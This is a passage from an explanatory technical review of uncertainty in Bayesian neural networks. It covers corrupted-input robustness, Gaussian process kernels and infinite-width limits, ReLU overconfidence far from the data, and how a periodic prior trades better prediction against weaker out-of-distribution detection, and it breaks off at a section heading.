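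Small weights matter more than explicit weight decay. Most networks start training with weights near zero, and a weight that receives no gradient stays where it started. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still competitive on corrupted digits. When they widened the range of the starting weights from 0.001 to up to 1, the networks became less robust to most corruptions. The optimiser also made some difference. Adam and Adadelta, two common alternatives to plain stochastic gradient descent, gave broadly similar results, but L-BFGS, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, did comparatively poorly. The researchers suspected that L-BFGS lacked regularisation, but a naive attempt to add some didn't help.

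Monte Carlo dropout also starts close to a MAP solution. If the full network barely responds to the border pixels, switching off some of its units should not make it respond much more. By the final epochs, the unconstrained weight combinations are small and hardly changing, so SWAG fits a small variance along them.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that SWAG had a better log-likelihood than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, particularly when the corruption was severe. Limiting the uncertainty to the input layer and first block of a ResNet improved the result further. Random first-layer weights are therefore not harmful in themselves. SWAG varies weights only within the range that training explores, whereas HMC varies them across everything the prior permits.

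Mean-field variational inference escapes for a different reason, and only partly. Return to the two pixels that were always equal. The true posterior is narrow for the sum of their weights and wide for the difference, which makes the two weights strongly correlated. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this correlation. If $\kappa$ measures how strongly the data constrain the sum, and the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field approximation gives each weight the variance

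$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + \kappa}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 9{,}900$, this is 0.0001. The difference between the weights should have kept its full prior variance, but the approximation shrinks that variance a hundredfold to keep the sum narrow. The approximation's best-known defect, underestimating uncertainty when weights are correlated, protects it here.

Mean-field variational inference loses this protection when a pixel is always black. The data don't constrain that pixel's weight, and the posterior doesn't correlate it with other weights, so the mean-field approximation matches the prior for that weight exactly. Variational inference with an unrestricted Gaussian is as vulnerable as the true posterior under any linear dependence. On their conference poster, Izmailov and colleagues list variational inference and stochastic-gradient sampling among the methods that can be affected.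 In the table of corrupted digits, mean-field inference falls between HMC and MAP under Gaussian noise, as expected if it is partially exposed. It also beats MAP by 18 points on brightened digits, but this must have some other cause, because constant directions already don't affect the MAP solution.

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights, which keeps the prior variance in directions where the training loss is flat. Sampling weights from this Gaussian can worsen predictions even on ordinary inputs. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) found that this happens only in networks with more weights than the data can determine. The problem became less severe when more training data reduced the number of unconstrained directions.

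*Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It restricts the Gaussian to weight changes that leave a linearised network's training predictions unchanged, and proves that predictive variance is higher on out-of-distribution data than on the training data. The unconstrained weights that ruin HMC's predictions on noisy digits here provide the variance that flags unfamiliar inputs, because the linear model keeps its mean prediction while its variance grows.

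Deep ensembles lose that signal. Their members all have weights near zero for the border, so nothing that appears there can make their predictions disagree. This helps when the border contains only noise, but an ensemble would miss an unfamiliar image if the only sign of its unfamiliarity lay in a direction in which the training data is constant.

### Whether the network should simply be unsure

A Bayesian might object that nothing has gone wrong. If a pixel is black in all 60,000 training images but bright in a new one, the training data contain no evidence about what the bright pixel means. The model should therefore be unsure, and the user should treat that uncertainty as a warning.

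Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from nearly the same situation, a logistic regression with two features, one of which hardly varies in training. That feature's coefficient is then almost impossible to distinguish from the intercept, so they want the model to be less certain when that feature takes a new value.

Izmailov and colleagues' reply that the corrupted images remain easy to recognise also applies to the digits, since Mu and Gilmer chose corruptions that left them legible. Another problem with the objection is that low confidence alone does not reduce accuracy. A network that gave the correct digit a probability of 15% and each of the others about 9.4% would be extremely unsure but still right. When HMC's accuracy falls to 22% on brightened digits, it usually ranks a wrong digit above the correct one. On heavily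 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the BNN was also well behind the deep ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration, so better uncertainty did not make up for the lost accuracy.

A distinction drawn by Slavutsky and Blei also counts against the objection. They point out that inputs can move far from the training data without making a model's predictions worse, and they want uncertainty to follow the expected loss of accuracy rather than the distance. Specks at the edge of an image do not change which digit is in the middle, so by that standard they call for little extra doubt.

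The objection is right about the inference, however. Given the model and prior, the posterior over the border weights is correct, and more HMC samples would not change it. The problem is the prior. It gives every weight the same independent Gaussian, so a pixel at the edge of the frame is as likely to matter as one in the centre, and its influence is unrelated to that of its neighbours. This prior is used out of habit, and few people would defend it as a belief about handwriting.

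Unlike the other ways a BNN can fail on unfamiliar inputs, this one makes networks disagree for reasons unrelated to what the image shows. On noisy digits, they disagree because random weights on the border pixels overwhelm the evidence about the digit that every network has learned to use.

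## Gaussian processes: uncertainty that does not follow the training data

Besides disagreeing for irrelevant reasons, networks drawn from the posterior can agree about inputs on which the training data offer no guidance. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argued that this can happen even with exact inference, and D'Angelo and Henning developed the argument in a longer paper, revised in 2022. Both papers use Gaussian processes, models whose posterior has an exact formula in regression. A BNN with infinitely wide layers becomes a Gaussian process, so the formula shows how a very wide BNN would behave with exact inference.

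### Two hypotheses

Return to the model class that contains only the functions $g$ and $h$, which both papers use as a thought experiment. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that $g$ is the true one. The epistemic variance of the prediction at an input $x$ is then

$$p(1-p)\,\big(g(x)-h(x)\big)^2$$

The training data affect only $p$, which is the same for every $x$. Evidence from one small region therefore removes the same fraction of the variance at every input, including those far away. A single observation can remove almost all of it. If $g$ and $h$ differ by 0.5 at a training input and the label noise has variance 0.01, one observation there typically multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000.

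In the talk accompanying their paper, Henning and colleagues said that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires both epistemic uncertainty and a class of functions rich enough to agree on the data and disagree everywhere else. The two-function class is not rich enough, and the speakers said they did not know how much the usual architectures and weight priors restrict the class of functions in neural networks.

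A large network can also end up in the two-function situation. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) showed that if the posterior settles on a single function as data accumulate, the predictive variance at any fixed input goes to zero, even though the weights may stay highly uncertain.

The condition is strong, because data from part of the input space may leave many functions possible elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement among these functions could remain even with infinite training data. They question whether it should then be called "epistemic", which usually means reducible by more data.

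### Kernels and posterior variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, and if the mean is zero, it specifies the whole distribution. When the covariance is large, we can learn a lot about the value at one input from the value at the other.

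Suppose we observe labels at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and let $k_*$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each of them. The posterior variance of the function at $x_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The labels do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on where the training inputs are and how the kernel relates them to $x_*$.

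With one training point at $x = 1$ and noise variance 0.01, the formula reduces to

$$k(x, x) - \frac{k(x, 1)^2}{k(1, 1) + 0.01}$$

The table compares two kernels. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $k(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, here with length scale $\ell = 1$. The linear kernel is $k(x, x') = xx'$.

| Input $x$ | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, linear kernel |
|---|---|---|
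| −1 | 0.982 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.636 | 0 |
| 1 (training point) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.089 |

With an RBF kernel, the Gaussian process behaves as people hope a BNN will. Its variance is small at the training point and rises equally on both sides, almost to the prior variance of 1.

The linear kernel corresponds to straight lines through the origin with a random slope. All such lines are zero at $x = 0$, so the variance there is zero although no data came from that point. At $x = -1$, on the other side of the origin, the variance is the same as at the training point. The inference is correct in both columns. If the true function is a line through the origin, one accurate observation determines its slope almost exactly.

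### Variance as a measure of density

D'Angelo and Henning explain the RBF kernel's good behaviour by rewriting the posterior variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i(x_*)$ depend on the new input and on all the training inputs. For the RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The sum resembles kernel density estimation, which estimates how common inputs are in each region by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training point and adding up the bumps. Loosely speaking, the variance is a constant minus the density of the training data. This gives a reason for using it to detect OOD inputs, if those are inputs of low density.

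The resemblance is only approximate. The coefficients can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With training points at 1 and 2 and the same kernel and noise as before, the point at 2 has a coefficient of about −0.35 for a prediction at 0. The variance is also less sensitive than a density estimate to the number of training points nearby, so it is a better indicator of whether there are any than of how many there are. Ten observations at $x = 1$ instead of one would make the estimated density around that point ten times higher, but would lower the variance at $x = 2$ only from 0.636 to 0.632.

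### From wide networks to Gaussian processes

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a BNN with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, give a short account of the argument. The output of a network with $H$ hidden units is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, \phi(u_j(x))$$

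where $u_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$, $\phi$ is the activation function and $v_j$ is the unit's output weight. If the units' weights are independent draws from the same prior, this is a sum of independent random terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any set of inputs, which makes $f$ a Gaussian process. Each output weight needs a prior variance of $\sigma_w^2 / H$, since otherwise the variance of the sum would grow without limit.

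The kernel is the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u(x))\, \phi(u(x'))\big]$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the prior variance of the bias. Choosing an activation function and a weight prior therefore also means choosing a kernel. Later work extended the result to deeper networks by applying the same step layer by layer.

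For regression with Gaussian noise, the formula then gives the exact posterior variance of an infinitely wide BNN, with no variational approximation or sampling error. Classification has no such formula, so D'Angelo and Henning treated most of their classification problems as regression on the labels −1 and 1.

### Why the argument fails for ReLU networks

With one hidden layer, $d$ input features and ReLU activations, the kernel is

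$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi} \sqrt{k_0(x, x)\, k_0(x', x')}\; \big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $k_0(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x^\top x' / d$ and $\cos\theta = k_0(x, x') / \sqrt{k_0(x, x)\, k_0(x', x')}$. The next table repeats the example with the training point at $x = 1$, taking $\sigma_b^2 = \sigma_w^2 = 1$.

| Input $x$ | Prior variance | Covariance with the training point | Posterior variance |
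|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.135 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 0.329 |
| 1 (training point) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.51 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 3.02 | 1.453 |

D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density argument does not apply here, and the table illustrates both. First, the prior variance is not constant, so uncertainty differs between inputs before any data arrive. Second, the covariance does not fall with distance. The function's value at the training point has a larger covariance with its value at 3 than at 2. Subtracting terms based on these covariances from a varying prior variance therefore no longer estimates a density.

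The posterior variance still rises on both sides of a single training point, so the uncertainty can still be useful even when the argument fails. The problem is worse in gaps between training points. With training points at −2 and 2, the RBF kernel keeps 96% of its prior variance at 0, while this ReLU kernel keeps only 24%.

The same problem appears in two dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning drew 50 training points from two concentric rings, one between radii 3 and 4 and the other between radii 8 and 9. A good detector should report high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel did so, but neither finite nor infinitely wide ReLU networks did. In a simpler test with two clusters of points, all the architectures fitted the labels well, but their uncertainties away from the clusters differed greatly, so task performance could not be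 used to tell which architecture would recognise an unfamiliar input.

### Networks of finite width

Real networks have layers of finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning checked the theory with HMC. They ran five parallel chains of 5,000 steps each on small networks, discarded the first 1,000 steps, and kept 1,000 samples in all. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding Gaussian processes. They also sampled networks for classification, where the exact formula is unavailable. Samples of a ReLU network with five hidden units again disagreed little in some regions without data.

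These comparisons are mainly maps that the reader judges by eye, for problems with one or two input dimensions. Henning and colleagues said that computational limits had restricted their results to low-dimensional problems. The experiments refute the idea that exact inference guarantees good detection, but they can't show how often detection fails on photographs.

The scale of the prior matters as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional regression problem, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same ReLU network two priors. Only one divided the variance of each weight by the width of the layer, as the infinite-width argument requires, so in a layer of 100 units the other prior's variance is 100 times larger. Both models fitted the training data well, so the data could hardly have helped a modeller choose between them, but their uncertainty elsewhere was very different.

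Recent studies have found similar behaviour, again on small problems. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trained networks on some regions of a function and tested them on the others. A wide ReLU network sampled with HMC was expected to become less certain in the unseen regions but did not, although its mean prediction was accurate in some of them. The same kind of network fitted with mean-field variational inference behaved the same way.

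Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained models on up to 10,000 points from two overlapping classes scattered around the origin, nearly all within a radius of a few dozen. They then tested the models at radii of about 100 and 700 to 1,000. ReLU ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave uncertainty close to zero at both distances, while a Gaussian process gave higher uncertainty than on ordinary data.

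But the Gaussian process's uncertainty far from the data shrank as the training set grew, because Grefsrud and colleagues refitted the kernel's overall variance each time and the fitted value fell. When they gave both classes exactly the same distribution, the Gaussian process lost its high uncertainty for distant points, and only a Dirichlet process mixture model, which explicitly models where the inputs lie, kept it. A suitable kernel can therefore lose its advantage when its scale is fitted to the labels. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three datasets, and none of their neural methods used an exact posterior.

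### Digits and clothing

D'Angelo and Henning's main test on images used split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs and makes telling each pair apart a separate task. They fitted exact Gaussian process regression to 1,000 images per task. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the uncertainty was much lower for one picture of clothing than for one real test digit.

This was a comparison of extremes. They had picked the most uncertain test digit and the least uncertain clothing image. It proves that no threshold could separate the two groups perfectly, but says little about typical images. Their AUROC figures, averaged over the five tasks, are more informative:

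| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine network, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine network, $\sigma_w^2 = 100$ | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

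The ReLU kernel ranked a random clothing image above a random digit 99.5% of the time, better than any of the RBF kernels. The two types did about equally well on unseen digits. The RBF kernels therefore had no practical advantage on images, even though they have a theoretical justification that the ReLU kernel lacks.

This happens because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show similar things. For two images 10 units apart, the RBF kernel gives a covariance of about $10^{-22}$ at length scale 1 and 0.61 at length scale 10. With a short length scale, even test digits fall outside the regions of low uncertainty around the training images, while with a long one, some clothing falls inside. No intermediate length scale separates digits from clothing, because some pictures of clothing are closer to a training digit than some test digits are. D'Angelo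 and Henning suggest that a kernel based on a better measure of image similarity might help.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, also found epistemic uncertainty useful in practice. With 5,000 or fewer training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, their Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from a single deterministic network. One would expect averaging to help most with small training sets, because they leave more functions possible. Their result is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's claim that Bayes' rule does not guarantee good detection.

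### Sampling from regions of low uncertainty

Researchers usually test a detector on a few chosen datasets. But no collection of datasets can cover much of what lies outside the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning propose checking the inputs for which the model has low uncertainty instead. One generates inputs with probability

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto \exp\!\big(-E(x)/T\big)$$

where the energy $E(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation at $x$ and $T$ is a temperature. If the uncertainty is trustworthy, the samples should resemble the training data. One can inspect them or measure how far their distribution is from that of the training inputs.

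They also used the idea to stop a model from forgetting. After fitting the left half of a one-dimensional function, they sampled inputs from regions of low uncertainty and labelled them with the model's own predictions. They then trained on these points together with real data from the right half. The result looked much like training on all the real data at once.

The choice of energy matters more than this success suggests. In the example with an RBF kernel and one training point, the standard deviation is about 0.1 at that point and never exceeds 1. At $T = 1$, the training point is therefore at most about 2.5 times as probable as any distant point, and in a large enough space nearly all the samples would come from far from it. D'Angelo and Henning mention an alternative, $E(x) = -\log(1 - \mathrm{Var}[f(x)])$, which makes the training point 55 times as probable as $x = 3$ and gives distant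 points almost no probability.

On split MNIST, neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel gave uncertainties suitable for generating digits. With the ReLU kernel, the points of lowest uncertainty on flat slices through image space barely looked like digits. The Gaussian process was therefore highly certain about images that resemble nothing in the training set, despite an AUROC of 0.995 on clothing images.

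### Activation functions with better kernels

Because the activation function determines the kernel, one can look for activations that lead to something like the RBF kernel. Periodic functions do this. Consider a unit that outputs $\sqrt{2}\sin(wx + b)$, with $b$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. For a fixed $w$, the product of its outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is

$$2\sin(wx + b)\sin(wx' + b) = \cos\big(w(x - x')\big) - \cos\big(w(x + x') + 2b\big)$$

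Averaging over $b$ removes the last term, so the kernel is the average of $\cos(w(x - x'))$ over the prior for $w$. This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the inputs, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. A Gaussian prior for $w$ gives exactly the RBF kernel. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) extends this result to triangular waves and a periodic version of the ReLU. It reports accuracy comparable to that of standard activations on in-distribution data, without overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution inputs.

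D'Angelo and Henning obtained similar uncertainty from a network with cosine activations in their two-dimensional tests. They also tried RBF networks, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own centre. With 500 hidden units, such a network was uncertain in the empty regions inside and between the rings. But its uncertainty declined far from the origin, because the prior places few centres there and so has low variance. Spreading the centres more widely moves this decline farther out but does not remove it.

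Stationarity does not guarantee useful uncertainty either. A periodic kernel is stationary, but data from one period can determine the function's values in all the others. The covariance must also shrink toward zero as the distance between inputs grows.

A modeller could instead set a prior directly over functions by choosing a Gaussian process and fitting the network's prior to match it. Sendera and colleagues did this by learning the activation function and the variances of the weights. They warn that the match holds only over the range of inputs used for fitting, and that a network may become overconfident or too uncertain beyond it. They too use periodic activations to address this.

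### ReLU confidence far from the data

Other work keeps the ReLU and examines what a Bayesian treatment guarantees very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\delta$, it eventually stays in one outermost region, where the network's raw outputs grow linearly with $\delta$. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for almost any input, the confidence of a single trained network therefore approaches 100%.

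Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. For two classes, a standard approximation gives the confidence as $s(|z(x)|)$, where $s(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function and

$$z(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the network's raw output and $v(x)$ is its variance. Far away, $m$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ and $v$ in proportion to $\delta^2$. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a constant. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the theorem states that

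$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} s\big(|z(\delta x)|\big) \;\le\; s\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The right-hand side is below 1, and a similar bound holds when all the layers are uncertain.

Confidence below 1 can still be far above 50%. For example, suppose that along some direction the mean is $m = 2\delta$ and the variance is $v = \delta^2$. The second row of the table gives the resulting confidence. The last row gives the confidence when $\delta^3/3$ is added to the variance, as in a later proposal.

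| Confidence at distance $\delta$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Gaussian over weights | 84% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| With added cubic variance | 83% | 82% | 63% | 54% |

In the second row, confidence rises with distance even though the epistemic variance grows without limit. This is consistent with Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem, which shows that, for networks without bias terms, confidence stays below its limiting value beyond some distance. The theorem does not imply that confidence falls towards 50%.

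The theorem also covers only two classes, and it assumes a Gaussian over the weights, which may approximate the true posterior poorly. Its proof uses the approximate formula for $z$. For the Laplace approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, but raising the variance also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. They chose the prior variance using both ordinary validation images and random noise, because ordinary images alone would not have shown how the model behaves far from the training data.

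In their experiments, a last-layer Laplace approximation separated pairs of CIFAR-10 classes from noise images multiplied by 100. Its AUROC was 0.995, compared with 0.113 for a single network. Its average confidence was 50.6% on the noise and 76.4% on ordinary images, while the single network's average confidence on ordinary images was 96.3%. The test noise was the same kind used for tuning, but much brighter.

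With more than two classes, the results varied. The same method had an AUROC of 1.00 on extremely bright noise when trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 0.096 when trained on all ten MNIST digits. Its average confidence on the noise in the MNIST case was 99.9%. A Laplace approximation covering every layer reached an AUROC of 0.973 on MNIST. The gains on real photographs were small. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964.

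In a later proposal, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), attributed the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. They added a Gaussian process built from infinitely many ReLUs to the trained network's output. The process has zero mean and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. The data can be centred and rescaled to lie near the origin, where the added variance is negligible. Far from the origin, the variance of the combined output outgrows the square of its mean, so with $C$ classes the model's confidence approaches $1/C$, the value for complete uncertainty.

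This guarantee also applies in a limit and relies on the same kinds of approximation. The added variance has little effect near the data, so the researchers also applied the method to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the training images than it is in pixel space. They measured false positive rates at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets. On MNIST, the rate fell from 24.8% with the last-layer Laplace approximation to 3.9% with their method. On CIFAR-10, it hardly changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the method on smoothed noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but made calibration on ordinary data slightly worse.

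Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training set. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that their scaled noise inputs are no longer images. The theorems address a real defect of ReLU networks far from the training data, but an image of an unknown class can lie well within the range of that data, where the theorems guarantee nothing.

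## The periodic function: better predictions with less uncertainty away from the data

A ReLU network's misplaced confidence far from the data is a usually unwanted by-product of its architecture. D'Angelo and Henning also describe a case in which the modeller deliberately removes the uncertainty by building correct knowledge into the prior. They argue that a prior that improves predictions in this way can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

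### Two priors for the same data

Their data come from a function that repeats at regular intervals, sampled over a limited range. They fitted two Gaussian processes to it. One had an RBF kernel, whose variance returns to its prior level away from the training points. The other had a periodic kernel, the exp-sine-squared kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{\ell^2}\sin^2\frac{\pi (x - x')}{p}\right)$$

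Here $p$ is the period and $\ell$ controls how quickly the function varies within one period. Inputs one period apart have a covariance of 1, the largest possible, so every function drawn from this prior repeats exactly.

Suppose we have six observations, evenly spaced over one period, with noise variance 0.01. Under the periodic kernel with $p = 2\pi$ and $\ell = 1$, the posterior variance never exceeds about 0.03, even a million periods away. An RBF kernel of length scale 1 is almost the same over short distances, but its posterior variance is back to the prior value of 1.00 four units past the last observation.

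D'Angelo and Henning compared how well their two models predicted:

| Prior | Training loss | Log marginal likelihood | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.111 ± 0.007 | −27.6 ± 0.5 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Periodic | 0.094 ± 0.006 | −23.5 ± 0.4 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |

The test error is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the held-out labels. The periodic prior halves it, but the error margins overlap, so this column alone is fairly weak evidence. The training loss isn't comparable with the test error because it uses a different formula and averages over functions drawn from the posterior.

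The log marginal likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the training labels before seeing them:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \log \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\, p(f)\, df$$

The log marginal likelihood is also the sum of the log probabilities of the labels when each is predicted from those before it. It therefore favours a prior that gives good predictions after only a few observations. The gap of 4.1 is much larger than the margins and means that the observed labels were about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. Modellers often use the marginal likelihood to choose between priors, and here they would choose the periodic one, which gives confident predictions far from the data.

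### The PAC-Bayes bound

D'Angelo and Henning explain the conflict with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about how badly a model can do on new data from the training distribution. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let $p$ be a prior over functions, fixed before seeing the data, and let $q$ be any distribution over functions chosen afterwards, such as the posterior. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $N$ independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

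$$R(q) \le \frac{1 - e^{-B}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}, \qquad \text{where } B = \beta R_{\mathcal{D}}(q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \log \delta}{N}$$

- $R(q)$ is the true risk, the expected loss on a new example for a function drawn at random from $q$.
- $R_{\mathcal{D}}(q)$ is the empirical risk, the same average over the training examples.
- $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the same penalty for moving away from the prior as in variational inference.
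- $\delta$ is the chance that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound false. D'Angelo and Henning set it to 0.05.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the weight of the empirical risk relative to the KL term. They set it to 2.

Squared error has no upper limit, so they used the loss $1 - \exp(-e^2)$ for an error of size $e$. This is close to $e^2$ when the error is small and approaches 1 when it is large. The bound applies to a single function drawn from $q$. Under this loss, the averaged prediction can have up to twice the risk of a single function, so a bound of 0.5 or more would guarantee nothing about the averaged prediction.

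For a given prior and dataset, minimising the bound means minimising

$$N\beta R_{\mathcal{D}}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

so a good model must fit the training data while staying close to its prior. With 100 examples and an empirical risk of 0.1, for instance, a KL term of 20 gives a bound of 0.40, while a KL term of 5 gives 0.28. The bound was lower for the periodic prior than for the RBF prior.

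A prior can keep the KL term small by concentrating on functions that fit the data. If it gives $M$ functions equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL term is $\log M$, which is 13.8 for a million functions and 0.7 for two. The earlier model class containing just $g$ and $h$ would therefore do very well by this measure if one of them is the true function, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a much wider range of functions.

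The log marginal likelihood contains the same penalty. For the exact posterior,

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{p(f \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(f \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\|\, p(f)\big)$$

This argument is weaker than it appears, because the KL term depends only on the function's values at the training inputs. Given those values, the prior and the posterior have the same distribution for the function everywhere else, so variety far from the data does not increase the KL term. A prior that is periodic over the range of the data and flexible beyond it would have the same KL term, marginal likelihood and bound as the fully periodic one, but it would be uncertain outside that range.

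To build such a prior, however, the modeller must know where the data will lie. D'Angelo and Henning note that modellers often add prior knowledge without knowing the range of the data. Someone who expects a periodic function usually picks a periodic kernel, which imposes periodicity on the whole line. This habit, which the bound does not require, causes the conflict.

### When the confidence is deserved

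Suppose the data are two years of day lengths at one latitude. Day length repeats almost exactly every year, so a periodic model can predict it for a date ten years ahead, and its low uncertainty is justified. An RBF model would give that date needlessly high uncertainty. The periodic model's only failure is that its uncertainty doesn't show that the date lies outside the two years of data.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of detection. D'Angelo and Henning introduce OOD detection as finding inputs "for which predictions should not be trusted". The date ten years ahead is OOD by their definition because it lies outside the range of the training data, but the prediction for it can be trusted. The model's low uncertainty on that date is therefore not a problem for a user who only wants to know when to distrust its predictions.

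Now suppose the data are hourly electricity demand over several ordinary weeks, and the next week contains a national holiday. The weekly pattern breaks, and the periodic model predicts the wrong demand with low uncertainty. The training data couldn't have revealed this, because a function that is periodic everywhere and one that is periodic only in ordinary weeks give the observed labels the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative odds the same as in the prior. Withheld test data from ordinary weeks can't distinguish them either.

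The periodic kernel is an extreme choice because it gives zero probability to any function that departs from the pattern, anywhere. A little doubt would change its behaviour considerably. In the example with six observations, suppose the modeller gives a 5% probability to the pattern ending outside the observed period, with a variance of 1 beyond that point. Where the periodic model's variance is 0.01, the combined variance is then at least

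$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

This is about twice the highest variance inside the observed period, so a detector would rank every distant input above every input from that period. Predictions within the observed period would not change. More data from that period would not remove this uncertainty, because both hypotheses predict the data equally well.

Rescaling the uncertainty after training would not have this effect. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty in a BNN is highly sensitive to the prior, and proposes scaling each kind by its own factor. This can fix uncertainty that is too large or too small overall. But if two inputs are a whole number of periods apart, their epistemic variances are equal, and multiplying both by the same factor keeps them equal, even if only one input lies within the range of the data.

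D'Angelo and Henning's example proves that exact inference with a correct and useful prior can predict better than inference with a vaguer prior, yet be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The example uses only one one-dimensional function and two kernels, so it does not prove that every improvement in prediction worsens detection.

### Evidence that the two aims are compatible

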